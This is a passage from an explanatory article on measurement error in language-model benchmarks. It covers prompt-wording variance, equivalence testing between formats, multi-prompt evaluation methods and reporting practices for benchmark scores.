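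Those last two shares look negligible, and Messing treats the 0.5% that way. But they are shares of the variance in single answers, and most of the rest averages out over a long test. Putting the published estimates into the formula, for one model at a fixed temperature with one prompt and one run, gives these approximate standard errors in percentage points:

| Items | Ignoring the prompt | Including the prompt |
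|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 14,000 | 0.3 | 5.4 |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the last row is close to a full run. Asking 200 items with each of five prompts gives a standard error of 3.3 points, so a thousand answers spread over five prompts give a more precise estimate than 14,000 answers to a single prompt.

Messing recommends adding items first and prompts later, which is sensible for short tests. By these estimates, the prompt becomes the larger source of error once a test has more than about 50 items. The 5.4 points are a rough estimate because they come from five wordings and an average over three models, two of which hardly reacted to the wording. A language model wrote the variants, and Messing warns that they may resemble each other more than the prompts people write, which would make the estimate too low.

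The same study simulated scores that varied with the prompt, temperature and judge (a model that grades the answers). The usual 95% interval, which ignores this variation, contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the additional items narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

The formula treats the prompts as a random sample, so, like Jo and Wilson's averages, it suits wordings better than pictures. Messing doesn't treat temperature as a random sample because researchers choose the setting deliberately, and they seem to choose JSON and pictures deliberately too. An evaluator would do better to vary the wording within each format and report a separate score and margin of error for each format.

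### Judges and contributors

The largest source of error depends on the test. Messing also had three models judge whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. Disagreement about particular responses made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 5%. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the result. Three judges with three wordings each would cost nine times as much as the simplest design and halve its standard error. The full design would cost 120 times as much as the simplest and reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

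How much of the variance the disagreement accounts for depends on the scale. About 94% of the judgements were "safe", and the share rises from 44% to 87% in logits.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory in *AI Cartography* to the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with open weights. Each observation was one model's score on one benchmark.

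| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of tuning or deployment | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The benchmark's 43% share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests, which don't affect a ranking if every model is tested on all six. The contributor, meaning whoever submitted the model, has a larger share than architecture, probably because contributors differ in their training data and methods. Hardy and colleagues point out that these differences between contributors are noise only for someone who wants to compare architectures.

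They then estimated a general ability for each model, controlling for contributor and type of tuning, and ranked the models again. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% kept its place. Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise strongly affects the top positions. Adjusting for tuning also explains part of the change, since it would lower any model that had reached the top through excellent tuning.

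Prompt format was not among the sources they separated. The closest variable was a label for submissions that used a chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. Models with this label were 1.8 units higher on the ability specific to following instructions and 1.0 lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. But the label overlaps with instruction tuning, so these differences could come from training rather than the format. Running the same models with and without the template would separate the two.

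### How to show that two formats give the same score

A developer who finds no significant difference between scores in JSON and prose can't conclude from this that the format doesn't matter, because a small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two formats. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that an equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researcher declared in advance.

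The standard method for testing whether two formats are equivalent is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 points, one test tries to reject the hypothesis that JSON is better by 2 points or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that prose is better by 2 points or more. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the formats are equivalent within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler way to read the result, which is to check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

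Suppose a model attempts 2,000 puzzles in both formats, and solves 130 only in JSON and 110 only in prose. The difference is 20 puzzles, or 1 percentage point. With n puzzles, and T and P for the numbers solved only in JSON and only in prose, the standard error is:

SE = √(T + P − (T − P)² / n) / n = √(240 − 0.2) / 2,000 = 0.77 points

The 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.77, or −0.3 to 2.3 points. It extends past 2, so the developer can't claim equivalence, even though McNemar's test shows no significant difference. The table shows the same proportions in tests of three sizes.

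| Puzzles | Solved only in JSON | Solved only in prose | McNemar's statistic | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 11 | 0.2 | −3.0 to 5.0 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 130 | 110 | 1.7 | −0.3 to 2.3 | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 325 | 275 | 4.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes |

The difference between the formats is statistically significant, since the test statistic of 4.2 is above the critical value of 3.84, but the formats are also equivalent within 2 points. Both results can hold because 5,000 puzzles are enough to show that a difference exists and that it is small.

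In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, twelve models scored equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 points, although four of them had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin may be fine for deciding whether a model is usable in Korean, but it is far too wide for a leaderboard on which neighbouring models differ by one point.

A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can always pick one that the data support. *NOLLI* took its margin from the tolerance it had used to sort puzzles by difficulty. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the narrowest margin that the data support. For the invented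 puzzles, that margin would be 5.0, 2.3 and 1.8 points in the three tests, and readers could decide whether the scores are close enough.

Showing equivalence within a narrower margin takes more puzzles. If 12% of results change between formats, as in the example, and the true difference is zero, a study needs about 2,600 puzzles for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, but only about 100 for a margin of 10 points. A benchmark of 400 puzzles is too small to reliably show equivalence within a margin much below 5 points.

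Measurement invariance also requires more than equivalent averages. In the example, the model's result changed on 240 of the 2,000 puzzles, and other models' scores might drop far more in one of the formats. The test supports the claim that this model scores about the same on these puzzles in JSON and in prose.

### Many prompts from few runs

Testing a model with 100 prompt templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that needs fewer. It tests each template on only a small sample of the questions, balanced so that every template and every question appears about equally often. A version of the Rasch model then fills in the missing answers, with templates in place of test-takers, so that θ describes how well a template works for the model being tested. On MMLU,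 this recovered the spread of scores over 100 templates quite accurately with only as many answers as two ordinary runs.

Different points in the spread of scores across prompts support different claims. Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user without that skill might get. For a dangerous ability, the upper end is the relevant one. Both ends are harder to estimate than the median and need more runs.

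They also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B always came first. Within a single subject, scores from the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Results from one prompt therefore support a claim about general knowledge better than a claim about a single subject such as chemistry.

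PromptEval assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same number of logits, so it cannot represent differential item functioning (DIF). That assumption seems acceptable for changes to separators and option labels. But if pictures made only counting puzzles harder, PromptEval's predictions for unobserved answers would be wrong for both counting puzzles and other puzzles, and the evaluator would need a separate term for each kind of item.

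A developer who tries many formats and publishes the best score on the items used to choose the format will tend to overstate the model's performance. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 4.6 points too high. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially when the budget is small.

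*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called SIREN. It takes a shortlist of prompts and a set of items not used in the prompt search, and repeatedly splits the items into two parts. One part sets each prompt's weight, and the other supplies the score. In tests with eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, the score of the winning prompt could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning the prompt had helped. SIREN needs a second set of items, which small benchmarks may not be able to spare.

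### What benchmarks and developers publish

NIST's AI 800-3 asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST estimates generalized accuracy with mixed models like the one described earlier for encodings. These give narrower margins of error but rely on more assumptions. NIST's universe consists of questions, so a claim that extends to other formats would also need a sample of formats.

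Current practice falls far short of this. Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks and three studies that used models to label text. Four of the benchmarks published margins of error that reflected the choice of items, but none accounted for the prompt given to the tested model. The same benchmark can also be run in different formats. Messing cites evidence that three common implementations of MMLU use different templates and rank the same models differently.

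Developers can also choose which scores to publish. According to research that Messing cites, Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the best variant's score. The research group Epoch AI partly checks developers' scores on GPQA Diamond by comparing them with results from its own standardised runs. If the two agree, that would show that others can reproduce the score, but not that it would hold in another format.

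Outsiders could check much more if they had models' answers to individual items. To show that releasing such data is feasible, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. OpenEval records each model's settings and stores the original item separately from the input the model received, so a researcher can find the same question in two formats and count how many models solved it in only one. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so many would still have too few models to test single items for DIF.

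The main objection is that published questions can end up in training data. NIST has started a testing programme that, as PYMNTS reported in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden from developers. This protects the questions, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults. The organisers of a hidden test could combine the two approaches by giving every item in several formats and releasing the results by item number, without the questions. Researchers could then measure format effects, though they couldn't see what the affected items had in common.

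Stating the format next to the score takes almost no effort. Under Messing's checklist, every study should report at least the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and the number of runs, and more thorough studies should try two or more prompts. A pilot with 30 items, two prompts and three runs needs 180 answers, which cost Messing less than a dollar for short replies. Long reasoning or pictures would cost more, but a developer that has already paid for a full benchmark run can afford a pilot of that size in each format it wants to make claims about.
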